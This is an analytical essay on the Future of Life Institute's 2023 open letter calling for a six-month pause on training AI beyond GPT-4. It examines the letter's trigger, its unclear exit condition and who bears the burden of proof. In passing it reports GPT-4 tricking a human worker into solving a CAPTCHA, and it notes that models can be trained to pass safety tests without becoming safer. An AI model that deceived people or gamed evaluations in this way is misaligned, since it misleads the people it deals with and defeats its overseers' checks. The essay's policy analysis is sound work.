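# The 2023 Open Letter for a Six-Month AI Pause: Its Trigger, Its Exit Condition and Its Burden of Proof

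## The letter and what it asked for

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit organisation that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter titled "Pause Giant AI Experiments". The letter asked every artificial intelligence laboratory to stop training its most powerful systems for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a pause if the laboratories did not quickly do so themselves. It had no legal force. "Pause Giant AI Experiments" argued that nobody should build the next generation of AI before there were good grounds for confidence in it, though it did not claim to know that these systems would do harm. This is precautionary reasoning, so the letter raises the same questions as any precautionary rule: what triggers the restriction, what lifts it, how much proof of safety is enough, and who has to supply that proof.

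The letter appeared during a commercial race. OpenAI, a San Francisco company, had released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and on 14 March 2023, eight days before the date on the letter, it released a more capable system, GPT-4. Both are large language models, which a developer trains by running enormous amounts of text through them and adjusting their internal numbers until they predict text well, before releasing them to the public. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam in OpenAI's own evaluation. According to GBH's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023), ChatGPT had already helped start a race between Microsoft and Google to unveil similar products. Anthropic, a start-up formed by former OpenAI researchers, was also building large models.

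FLI's staff wrote the letter. They consulted the heads of several non-governmental organisations and AI experts including Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the University of Montreal, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the other signatories learned of the letter only when FLI asked them to sign.

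Bengio and Russell head FLI's list of prominent signatories, which also includes Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. A few research scientists at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, signed as individuals, but the list contains no executive of OpenAI, Microsoft, Google or Anthropic, the companies whose training runs were at issue. Musk's signature also drew attention because his foundation was a major donor to FLI, as Reuters reported in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Reuters also reported that four AI experts objected to the letter's use of their work.

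The letter reached the wider public on 29 March, when Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, gave the first count of signatures. Somebody had shared the letter on social media before FLI was ready, and pranksters had added people who never signed. FLI says it then tightened its checks. Its copy of the letter from 5 May 2023 shows 27,565 signatures, and by September it reported more than 30,000. However, Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, had already claimed over 30,000 on 31 March, which conflicts with the lower count in May. Perhaps the earlier total included unverified names.

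### The operative sentences

The letter is about two pages long and moves from its grounds to a rule, then to a request. The grounds are that AI systems are becoming competitive with humans at general tasks, and that laboratories are in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, including their makers, can understand, predict or reliably control. The letter then asks the reader four questions, about propaganda, jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace us, and losing control of civilisation. It adds that unelected technology executives must not decide these matters.

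The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) would allow the development of powerful AI "only once we are confident" that it will have "positive" effects and "manageable" risks. This confidence clause sets two conditions, and a system must meet both. A system with manageable risks would still fail if its effects were bad on balance. The letter adds that the confidence "must be well justified" and must increase with the size of a system's potential effects. It does not specify who "we" are.

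Between the rule and the request, the letter quotes OpenAI. In a recent statement on artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at nearly any task), the company had said that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced projects to limit the growth of the computing power they used. The drafters reply, "That point is now." Quoting OpenAI was clever because the leading developer had already accepted that outside review and limits on scale could be justified, so the drafters needed only to dispute the timing.

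The letter calls on all AI laboratories to immediately pause, for "at least 6 months", the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", a phrase it does not define. It sets no maximum length for the pause. The request covers only training, so a company could keep selling or improving GPT-4 without breaching it, and FLI confirmed in its FAQ that systems already on the market could stay there.

The letter asked that the pause be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors". These three requirements address a laboratory's worry that its competitors will carry on if it stops. A company that stops while a rival trains a larger model loses ground without making the world safer. A promise that outsiders cannot check does little better, because each company has reason to doubt the others. In its FAQ, FLI supposed that the laboratories "would like a pause" but felt competitive pressure to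 continue, and hoped that a public commitment by all of them would relieve it. Kahn pointed out on the day of the launch that the letter does not explain how anyone would verify a pause. It also does not name the key actors, though FLI later described them as "a very small pool".

The letter says that if the laboratories' own pause "cannot be enacted quickly", governments should impose a moratorium. A moratorium is a suspension intended to be temporary, whether adopted voluntarily or imposed by law. This fallback clause sets no deadline and names no particular government.

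The letter then sets out how the laboratories should spend the pause. Together with independent experts, they should write a shared set of safety protocols, which outside experts would rigorously audit and oversee. Under the reasonable-doubt clause, these protocols should ensure that the systems adhering to them are "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". That standard comes from the criminal courts, where it describes how sure a jury must be to convict. Strictly, the clause describes what the protocols should achieve. Whether the pause must continue until they achieve it depends on how one reads the clause alongside the rest of the letter.

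The last operative sentence limits the request: "This does not mean a pause on AI development in general". The letter describes the pause as a step back from a race towards ever larger and less predictable models. It calls for research to continue but to focus on making existing systems safer, more accurate and easier to interpret. In parallel, it wants developers to work with policymakers on new regulators, the tracking of large pools of computing power, auditing, liability for harm and public money for safety research. It also says that society has paused other technologies with potentially catastrophic effects, and a footnote lists human cloning, modification of the human germline, gain-of-function research (experiments that make pathogens more dangerous) and eugenics as examples.

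### Precaution, burden, standard and default

Rules of this kind have a history outside AI, mostly in environmental and health policy, where they are called the precautionary principle. The principle is a family of rules for acting against serious possible harm before the science is settled. The weak form holds that uncertainty is no reason to refuse protective measures. An official who suspects that a batch of cheese has made people ill may recall it before the laboratory confirms the cause, and the cheesemaker cannot block the recall merely by pointing out that the evidence is incomplete. The official still needs some case for acting, and may decide that the case is too weak. The strong form requires a possibly harmful activity to stop until the people who want to continue it show that it is safe enough.

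New medicines are the familiar example of the strong form. In the United States, a company must convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is safe and that its benefits outweigh its risks. Until the company does so, the default is that the drug stays off the market.

Now suppose the trial results are inconclusive. Some patients improved, a few developed heart trouble, and the numbers are too small to tell whether the drug was to blame. Nobody has shown that the drug is dangerous, but the company still loses because it bears the burden of proof, which is the duty to supply evidence. The side with this burden loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be to meet the burden.

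American companies, by contrast, can generally sell dietary supplements without prior approval, and the regulator must show that a product is unsafe before forcing it off the market. A supplement with the same muddled findings would stay on sale, because the default and the side that bears the burden of proof are different.

The burden of proof and the standard of proof can also vary independently. A rule might require developers to prove safety but accept a two-page declaration as proof, or it might leave the burden with the state but let it act on modest suspicion. The label "precautionary" is therefore a poor guide to how strict a rule will be.

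A restriction's trigger is what brings it into force, and its exit condition is what would lift it. For a new drug, the trigger is the company's wish to market it, and the exit condition is FDA approval. The letter's trigger is the training of a system more powerful than GPT-4, but its exit condition is harder to identify.

Max Tegmark, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) physicist who is FLI's president, has made the comparison with medicines himself. Speaking to Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, he called for "an FDA for AI", under which companies that need longer to demonstrate that something is safe would have to wait longer. He said this six months after the letter, which does not mention drug approval. The precedents in the letter's footnotes are instead things that societies have banned or halted.

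### What FLI published afterwards

What Tegmark said in September differs from what thousands of people signed in the spring, and the same difficulty arises elsewhere. FLI kept explaining its proposal after it published the letter, usually in more exact terms than the letter contains, and the letter's web page now links to those explanations.

FLI's companion FAQ, dated 31 March 2023, opens with a disclaimer that its answers do not necessarily reflect the signatories' views. FLI calls it a "live document" that it will keep updating. In it, FLI suggests that a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold of computing power, and concedes that the governance measures it wants will take longer than six months. It also cites a precedent that the letter does not mention, the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had halted experiments with recombinant DNA worked out rules for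 resuming them.

The second document, the Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), is a policy brief published on 12 April and revised a week later. It advises governments on what to do whether or not the laboratories heed the letter. The two most demanding of its seven recommendations would make access to large amounts of specialised computing power conditional on a comprehensive risk assessment, and would require accredited outside auditors to certify high-risk systems before deployment. The others cover national AI agencies, liability, leaks of models, funding for safety research and standards for identifying AI-generated content. By September FLI was recommending licences that would depend on developers proving their systems safe, as it announced in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023).

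These documents are good evidence of what FLI wanted and, since FLI's staff drafted the letter, some evidence of what the drafters meant by it. They are not evidence of what the signatories accepted, since someone who signed in March could not have read the April brief and may well have signed because the letter was vague where the brief is specific.

### What the signatories had in mind

For *Why They're Worried* (2023), the MIT students Struckman and Kupiec wrote to the first hundred signatories whose email addresses were public and to nearly every early signatory with a connection to MIT. From 143 emails they received 37 contributions, and they spoke personally with 21 signatories. They did the work for a university course and it was not peer reviewed, though they later published a short version in *Communications of the ACM*. They put the total number of signatures at over 50,000, which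 conflicts with FLI's own counts. FLI's counts are preferable because it kept the list.

In "Why They're Worried", a study of the letter's signatories, almost none of the respondents had signed with much hope of a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signatory had expected one. Others objected to the text itself. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", while Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. The respondents signed anyway, to get the attention of regulators or the public, or to give cautious companies a justification for slowing down. They shared the belief that AI development was moving too fast.

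Some signatories did want the pause. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, thought that stepping back would be "a particularly wise decision". James Koppel, a software researcher, went further. He held that systems more powerful than GPT-4 were not safe to develop, and that even a 1% chance of AI eradicating humankind would be reason enough not to pursue it. Perilli, who also signed, did not want OpenAI or any other company to stop what it was doing.

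Struckman and Kupiec received 37 replies, from about a quarter of the people they wrote to, and they acknowledge "an exceptionally small sample size and unabashed sampling bias". Their study cannot establish what share of the roughly 30,000 signatories accepted the confidence clause or the reasonable-doubt clause. It does include a few clear cases of people who signed without accepting them, among early signatories whose names gave the letter much of its weight. FLI also acknowledged in its FAQ that not all signatories agreed with the letter "a hundred percent". The letter's conditions are therefore best read as those of the text and the staff who drafted it. There is not enough evidence to say that thousands of experts demanded proof of safety beyond a reasonable doubt.

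Tegmark, the proposal's chief advocate, told Albergotti that he "was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause", and that his key goal had been to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down. If so, I think it is pedantic to examine the wording of the six-month term, but not the wording of the rest of the proposal.

FLI published detailed recommendations within three weeks of the letter. A year after the letter, Aguirre (2024), writing as FLI's executive director in *The Pause Letter*, called the letter's measures "more urgent than ever". FLI's staff clearly meant the conditions as a guide to policy, whatever they thought of the chances of success.

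No laboratory paused in response. SiliconANGLE reported that in April 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an audience at MIT that his company was not training a successor to GPT-4, but the letter had asked for a pause that included all key actors. At the end of May, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI on a statement on AI risk and next steps* (2023) found "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown". A year after the letter, Aguirre wrote that the companies had if anything sped up, with vast investments in the infrastructure for training still larger systems.

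## The trigger for the pause

In April 2023, Sam Altman said that OpenAI was not training a successor to GPT-4, which came close to claiming that the company was already doing what the letter asked. Checking this requires knowing which training runs the letter covered, and the phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" does not make that clear.

### One company's model as the line

The pause would apply to training, so it would begin before a system exists. A sensible reason for stepping in so early is that a company can use a new model internally, and thieves can steal it, long before the public sees it. Alaga and Schuett accept this in *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, although they think that most dangerous scenarios require a company to release the model.

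Because the pause applies to training, a laboratory that wants to know whether the letter covers its next run must judge how powerful the model will be before there is a model to test. A drug regulator, by contrast, examines a drug that the company has already made.

The letter also sets its limit relative to one company's product, OpenAI's GPT-4. In April 2023, a laboratory whose best model was well short of GPT-4 could have kept training stronger ones until it drew level, while OpenAI could have trained nothing better than what it already had. FLI may have intended this, since it aimed to stop the most advanced systems from becoming more powerful, but the pause would at first have restricted OpenAI heavily and most other companies very little.

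It is unclear which version of GPT-4 the drafters meant. Alaga and Schuett note, citing OpenAI's documentation, that the version outside evaluators tested before release differed from the one OpenAI released. OpenAI later sold further versions as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. The result of comparing a new model with "GPT-4" depends on which version is used.

The letter gives no measure for "more powerful". In its FAQ, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) responded to the objection that "we don't even know" what the phrase means by saying that most researchers regard the total computation in a training run as "a good proxy" for power. This suggested a compute threshold, but FLI gave no number. Elsewhere in the FAQ, it describes the request as covering "models larger than GPT-4", and a model's size usually means the number of its parameters, or adjustable internal values. Within nine days of the letter's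 date, FLI had described the same limit in terms of power, size and computation.

### Compute and capability

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). On the compute reading of the trigger, the pause would cover any training run that uses more FLOP than GPT-4's did. On the capability reading, it would cover training any system that can do more than GPT-4, or do the same things better.

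The wording suggests that the trigger is compute. The drafters object to "ever-larger" models but encourage work to make existing ones more accurate, and a more accurate GPT-4 would presumably be more powerful. If the trigger were capability, the letter would therefore forbid some of the work it recommends. However, the drafters' reasons for a pause support the capability reading, because a model could spread propaganda or escape control if it were capable enough, however little compute was used to train it.

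Compute also has the advantage that a laboratory can estimate roughly how much a training run will need before it starts. Governments can trace the specialised chips, which come from a small number of suppliers. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals for AI treaties and found that most set their limits in training compute. The campaign group PauseAI adds a capability test to its proposal, covering models that it expects to exceed GPT-4, but concedes that capabilities are hard to predict and the test may be hard to enforce.

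If the letter's trigger is read as a compute threshold, a rival laboratory trying to comply would have had to guess the number, because OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's training compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, estimates it at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the hardware and the length of the training run, and labels the estimate low-precision.

In March 2023, it hardly mattered whether "more powerful than GPT-4" referred to training compute or capability, because both readings covered the same few projects. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* lists GPT-4 as the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and any much larger run would very probably have produced a more capable model. By June 2025, however, Epoch had identified over 30 publicly announced models above 10²⁵ FLOP.

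Epoch describes these models as trained "at the scale of GPT-4", but 10²⁵ is less than half of its estimate for GPT-4. Its list contains 33 models and gives individual estimates for 25 of them, including GPT-4. Of the other 24, fourteen have a higher estimate than GPT-4, one has the same, and nine have a lower one. Even the count of fourteen is uncertain, because the estimate for GPT-4 Turbo is only about 5% higher than the one for GPT-4, a difference far smaller than the likely error.

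Using such a list to compare compute with capability has a further problem. Where developers published too little information, Epoch inferred a model's compute from its scores on standard tests, as it did for models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Because those compute figures are derived from capability, they cannot show whether a model's capability differs from what its compute would predict. Testing that requires a model whose compute is known independently.

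The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, after training it for 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours on better chips and performed about as well or worse. DeepSeek-V3's training took an estimated 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a seventh of the estimate for GPT-4, while the Llama model's took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly twice the estimate for GPT-4. Meta built the Llama model to compete with GPT-4 and its successors. It is hard to deny that DeepSeek-V3 is more capable than the GPT-4 of March 2023, so the pause would cover it if "more powerful than GPT-4" refers to capability, but not if it refers to training compute.

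Some people doubted DeepSeek's numbers because the model seemed too good to have been trained with so little compute. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* defends the compute estimate, which implies that the chips ran at about 23% of their theoretical speed. Even if they had run at full speed throughout, which no real training run achieves, the reported hours would yield about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, still less than the estimate for GPT-4, so a sceptic would have to reject the hours themselves. Epoch attributes the model's performance to better algorithms. It points out that Meta's Llama 3 70B used about twice the compute but did significantly worse because it lacked DeepSeek's improvements to the model's design.

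A pause on large training runs would not have stopped that kind of improvement. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations behind DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 and estimated the compute used to develop each one. He concluded that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow such innovation dramatically. Alaga and Schuett describe how developers limited to training small models during a pause might refine their methods, then apply all the refinements at once to a large model when the pause ended. Capabilities could then jump suddenly and catch regulators off guard.

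Conversely, a laboratory that used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a badly designed model might end up with something worse than GPT-4, yet the attempt would have been forbidden under the compute reading. Even within a single company, more compute does not always mean a better model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, at least in the final run. The total was probably higher if the experiments leading up to that run are counted, so anyone who sets a compute limit must also decide which operations to count.

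The leading models now far exceed GPT-4 in both training compute and capability, so the choice between the two readings makes little difference at the frontier. Epoch estimates that Grok-3, which Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, about 22 times its estimate for GPT-4. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that one site could complete that many each month, and expected a Microsoft site to manage over 225 a month by the end of 2027. The evaluation organisation METR measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives GPT-4 about three and a half minutes. By May 2026 METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned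 that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

The letter's trigger did not need to last three years if the pause really would have ended after about six months. But a limit fixed at GPT-4 would become stricter every year it stayed in force, until it covered models nowhere near the frontier.

### How FLI and governments drew the line later

The Future of Life Institute corrected the trigger in its *AI Governance Scorecard and Safety Standards Policy* (2023), published on 30 October. The policy sorts AI systems into four safety levels, borrowing most of the descriptions from Anthropic's safety policy. A system reaches the third level if its developer either trains it with 10²⁶ FLOP or gives it certain capabilities, such as substantially increasing the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or a textbook. It reaches the fourth level if it either is trained with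 10²⁷ FLOP or could enable AI that does all economically valuable intellectual work as well as human experts.

This policy would have handled a case like DeepSeek-V3 better than the letter does. That model was trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, far below the compute threshold, but a regulator who found that it gave serious help to a would-be bomb-maker could still place it on the third level. The letter compared systems with GPT-4, whereas the policy's capability test measures how much harm a system could do, so a model that merely wrote better essays than GPT-4 would not qualify.

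The policy only partly fixes the problem because, like the letter, it applies before training. At the third level, a national authority must approve the laboratory's safety plan before the run begins, when nobody has observed the model's capabilities. Compute is the only test anyone can apply with confidence at that point, because the capability test depends on a forecast. The capability test is more useful after training, when the authorities decide whether to allow deployment. FLI puts the burden of proof on the laboratory at both stages.

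Governments also used training compute to set thresholds. The European Union's AI Act treats general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as posing "systemic risk" and gives their developers additional duties. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report to the government on models above 10²⁶ FLOP. President Biden signed the order on the day FLI published its policy, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

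| Threshold | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with GPT-4's estimate | What applies above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | about half | additional duties on the developer |
| The letter, on the compute reading | about 2.1 × 10²⁵ | equal | no training during the pause |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10²⁶ | about 5 times | reports to the government |
| FLI policy, third level | 10²⁶ | about 5 times | a national authority approves the safety plan before training |
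| FLI policy, fourth level | 10²⁷ | about 48 times | an international agency approves the safety plan before training |

The letter's threshold falls between the lowest and highest compared here, but only the letter would have stopped training outright. GPT-4 is above the European threshold and well below the American one. The letter would have forbidden a training run with twice GPT-4's compute, while FLI's own later policy would have allowed it without prior approval if the laboratory did not expect dangerous capabilities.

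These thresholds will need revising, and there are good reasons both to lower and to raise them. FLI's policy allows the international agency to lower them as algorithms improve, since a developer can then reach the same capability with less compute. Epoch AI points out that a fixed threshold will cover a large number of models unless regulators raise it over time. The threshold has to fall if the concern is what a model can do, but rise if regulators want to watch only the few most advanced projects. The letter sought to restrain the most advanced projects because of what their models might be able to do, but its threshold is tied to GPT-4 and does not move in either direction.

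### Novelty or evidence of danger

The letter calls for a pause in training any model more powerful than those that already existed, or at least more powerful than GPT-4, even if nobody has found anything wrong with it. In this sense the trigger is novelty, and critics object that such a rule could stop almost any new technology. The evidence about GPT-4 itself was, if anything, reassuring. Before its release, OpenAI let ARC Evals, an outside testing group, look for dangerous capabilities, and the group concluded that the version it tested did not have them.

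Alaga and Schuett propose pausing when tests find danger instead. Developers or outside auditors would test the most advanced models for abilities such as discovering security flaws in software, manipulating people or helping to develop biological weapons. If a model failed, its developer would stop training it and stop developing and deploying similar models. Other developers would be told of the result and stop similar work too. The model's developer would then investigate the failure and add safeguards, and work would resume only when the model reached a safety threshold. They name the trigger as one of the main differences between their scheme and a general moratorium such as the letter's.

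A pause triggered by dangerous capabilities would be rarer than the letter's but wider in scope. The letter covers only training, while Alaga and Schuett would have developers restrict access to similar models they had already released. Their kind of pause also has more support among specialists. In a survey of 51 experts that they cite, 93% agreed that laboratories should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. An expert who agrees with that may well reject a pause that starts before anyone has detected such capabilities.

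The argument for the letter's approach is that tests may miss the danger. Scholefield and colleagues call the testing of AI models an immature science. Small changes in how testers phrase a question can significantly change a model's results, and nobody can anticipate every way a system might do harm. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests such models for the government, has said that its evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. Developers may also train a model to pass the tests without making it any safer. Alaga and Schuett acknowledge these weaknesses and add that by the time a model fails a test, it may already be so dangerous that stopping its training is not enough.

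They also leave their own trigger undefined. They write that setting the point at which a model fails is one of the most important and most difficult parts of the scheme, but they decline to suggest where it should be. Their proposal is no more precise than the letter. The letter's "more powerful than GPT-4" at least referred to something every laboratory could recognise in 2023, while "sufficiently dangerous" had no agreed meaning.

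The letter's approach risks stopping harmless models, which has real drawbacks. One is that people who hear warnings about harmless models may ignore a justified warning later. Alaga and Schuett suspect that the letter strengthened the backlash against concern about catastrophic risks, because sceptics saw a gap between the alarm and what current systems could do.

The novelty trigger will stop some harmless models, and the evaluation trigger will let some dangerous ones through. If the harm could be catastrophic and irreversible, the second mistake is much worse, which is the best reason to prefer the letter's trigger. Scholefield and colleagues combine the two approaches by recommending rigorous oversight of models above a compute threshold, with authority to pause their development if auditors find the risks unacceptable. Compute is a crude measure, and it seems to me better suited to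 deciding which models to examine than which to stop, although this approach works only if the auditors' tests are good enough.

### "That point is now"

The letter's case for acting in March 2023 relies heavily on a sentence from OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* that reads rather differently in context. OpenAI first wrote that companies should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems. The quoted sentence, which begins "At some point," comes next and mentions limiting the growth of compute, which would still allow some growth. The letter agrees with that sentence but asks for something stronger, a halt of at least six months to all training of systems more powerful than GPT-4.

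OpenAI's argument in that document also weighs against a pause. It holds that society adapts better to a series of gradually improving systems than to a sudden leap, and that its best safety work "has come from working with our most capable models". On this view, a pause would delay safety research as well as capabilities. But another passage in the document would have supported the letter better than the one it used. OpenAI predicted that coordination among leading developers "to slow down at critical junctures will likely be important", possibly just to give society time to adapt, which is much closer to what the letter asked for.

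OpenAI did not say how anyone would recognise the point at which review became necessary. Astral Codex Ten, in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, mocked this by imagining an oil company that promises to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. A promise to be careful later is worth little if whoever made it also decides when to start. The drafters replied, "That point is now". They were right to press OpenAI for a date, but they still needed to show why it should be March 2023.

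The Future of Life Institute's letter gives its evidence in footnotes. One footnote cites twelve works for the claim that AI can pose profound risks, including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a book by Tegmark. All but one date from 2022 or earlier, so they can support the view that advanced AI is dangerous in general but offer little evidence about the next model after GPT-4. Another footnote cites interviews in which Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, acknowledged risks or urged caution. Only the footnote on AI's new abilities bears directly on the timing of the pause. It cites OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, an early study of GPT-4 by Microsoft researchers.

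Those two documents show that GPT-4 was highly capable, which is some reason to expect a more capable successor, but they do not show that the successor would be dangerous. FLI added some cases of harm in its FAQ. Researchers had shown that a model built to design medicines could design biochemical weapons, GPT-4 had tricked a human worker into solving a CAPTCHA, and a person had died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot. The pause would not have covered any of the systems involved, since none was more powerful than GPT-4.

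A better reason for acting at once was that planning had fallen behind. The letter says that the careful planning and management AI calls for "is not happening". Safety rules take time to write, so if laboratories and governments wait for proof that a particular model is dangerous, they will start too late. I find this a persuasive argument for starting work on the rules immediately. But it would have been equally persuasive a year earlier, and it does not explain why the limit should be GPT-4, except that GPT-4 was the most powerful model anyone had released at the time.

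## The condition for ending the pause

The letter does not state when a laboratory could resume training. A laboratory that stopped in March 2023 would have had to infer the exit condition from four passages that serve other purposes: the six-month term, the confidence clause, the request for safety protocols and the list of new institutions for governing AI. Depending on which passage it relied on, it might have resumed training that autumn or might still be paused.

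### Four candidates

The end of six months is the obvious candidate for the exit condition, because the letter mentions no other length of time. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) encouraged this reading in its FAQ, which drops the letter's words "at least" and describes a pause "for 6 months". FLI also told people who feared that other countries would overtake the leading laboratories that six months was not long enough for others to catch up. This is reassuring only if training resumes after six months. FLI marked the letter's expiry with a press release in September 2023, although *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later* acknowledged that a pause "never materialized".

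The letter calls for a pause of "at least 6 months". This sets a minimum length and implies an assessment before the pause ends, but the letter does not specify who would make that assessment or what they would look for.

The confidence clause at least has the form of an exit condition, since it allows powerful AI to be developed "only once" we are confident in it. The next paragraph begins with "Therefore" and calls for the pause. If laboratories should stop because nobody yet has well-founded confidence, they should presumably stay stopped until that confidence exists, however much evidence it requires.

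But the clause covers powerful AI in general, whereas the pause covers only systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter also requires confidence to increase with the potential effects of "a system", so a laboratory would have to justify its confidence one system at a time. Justified confidence in one model would be no reason to release every other laboratory from the pause. The clause makes more sense as a standing rule that applies before and after any pause than as a condition for ending one.

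The letter asked laboratories to "use this pause" to write safety protocols, so the pause could end once the protocols were written. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) made this connection explicit in its April 2023 policy brief, where it wrote that it had called for laboratories to pause "until they have protocols in place" to ensure that systems are safe beyond a reasonable doubt. The letter did not include this "until" condition, although FLI presented it as a summary of what it had already asked for. The same page of the brief repeats the six-month minimum, so FLI apparently meant both conditions to hold.

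On this reading, no laboratory could end the pause alone. The laboratories had to write "shared" protocols "jointly" and then implement them, so any one of them could prolong the pause for the others by refusing to agree. A company well behind GPT-4 would have had a motive to refuse, because it could go on training better models while OpenAI paused.

The list of governance institutions is the weakest candidate, because the passage requires developers only to "accelerate" the building of these institutions, "in parallel" with everything else, and not to finish it. FLI had conceded in the FAQ that it did not expect them to finish within six months, and in the brief it described AI governance as a task that would extend far beyond any pause. In this candidate's favor, the drafters wrote that developers "must" work on the institutions with policymakers, whereas they only "should" work on the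 protocols. The drafters also complained that nobody was planning for advanced AI with the care it deserved, which suggests that the pause should last until somebody does.

### A laboratory in September 2023

Suppose a laboratory read the letter on 22 March 2023 and stopped a training run that would have produced a model more powerful than GPT-4. Six months later, it wants to know whether it can resume the run.

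| Exit condition | What the laboratory needs | Position on 22 September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| End of six months | the date | it can resume |
| Confidence clause | well-justified confidence in the system it wants to train | it stays stopped, unless its own confidence is enough |
| Safety protocols | one set of protocols that all the laboratories follow and outsiders audit | it stays stopped |
| Governance institutions | new laws, agencies and public funding | it stays stopped, perhaps for years |

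The statements that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) collected from signatories for the anniversary support the last three rows. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry, noted that no new laws had passed and that nobody had found a way to guarantee that language models would behave ethically. He was "just as concerned" as in March, if not more so. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and FLI, complained that companies were deploying advanced systems without even proving them safe.

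The laboratories had begun work on protocols. In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House that they would have their models tested before release, partly by outsiders. On 19 September, three days before the letter was six months old, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied its safeguards to its models' capabilities. But the July promises were general and voluntary, and Anthropic had written its policy for itself, so neither was a shared set of rules audited by outside experts.

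So our laboratory could have restarted under one of the four conditions but not the other three, and FLI did not settle which one applied. On the letter's anniversary, its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, criticised AI companies for being "unable or unwilling to say when or even how such a slowdown might occur". The complaint was reasonable, but FLI had not said when the slowdown it wanted would end.

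The exit condition would have affected the laboratory's behaviour long before September. If only the date mattered, the laboratory could have spent the six months buying chips and refining its methods, without doing any safety work. If it had to finish safety protocols before it could resume training, it would have had a much better incentive to do that work. If it needed new institutions, it would have had to wait for legislatures, which it could lobby but not control. That wait would have been long in the United States, where Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was still suggesting in November 2026 that legislation should require testing by government agencies or licensed third parties, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

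The best reconstruction combines three of the passages: the pause would end after six months or when the protocols were working, whichever came later, and the confidence clause would then apply to each new system. This reading fits the letter's wording and the April brief, but not FLI's assurance about other countries, because nobody could promise that the protocols would take only six months, and every extra month would give competitors more time to catch up.

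### Why six months, and when to resume

Critics noticed the gap within days. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, was spending the year at OpenAI working on the theory of AI safety. He thought extreme caution about AI "far from absurd" and could imagine circumstances in which he would support a pause. But in *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, he put four questions to the signatories before he would join them, two of them about the exit. He asked why the pause should last six months rather than six weeks or six years, and when anyone would know that it was safe to resume, or at least that pausing had become riskier than carrying on.

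A friend who had signed the letter gave Aaronson one reason for a six-month pause. Academics had begun writing papers on ChatGPT's safety problems, but the work became obsolete when OpenAI released GPT-4 a few months later. They were now writing papers about GPT-4 and expected the same to happen with GPT-5. Aaronson replied that six months might not save civilisation but was just enough time to get papers into academic conferences.

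The joke is unfair to the friend, who was right that outsiders cannot find the faults in a model if its successor arrives before they have finished studying it. But the same difficulty would return with GPT-5 and every model after that. The friend needed a minimum interval between generations of models, which a single pause does not provide.

FLI gave a political reason in its FAQ, where it wrote that a pause could "help channel the political will" for measures that would take longer. Six months is a sensible choice for that purpose, because companies could consider a pause that short and governments would still have time to notice it. But this is no reason to expect the dangers to be under control when the six months end.

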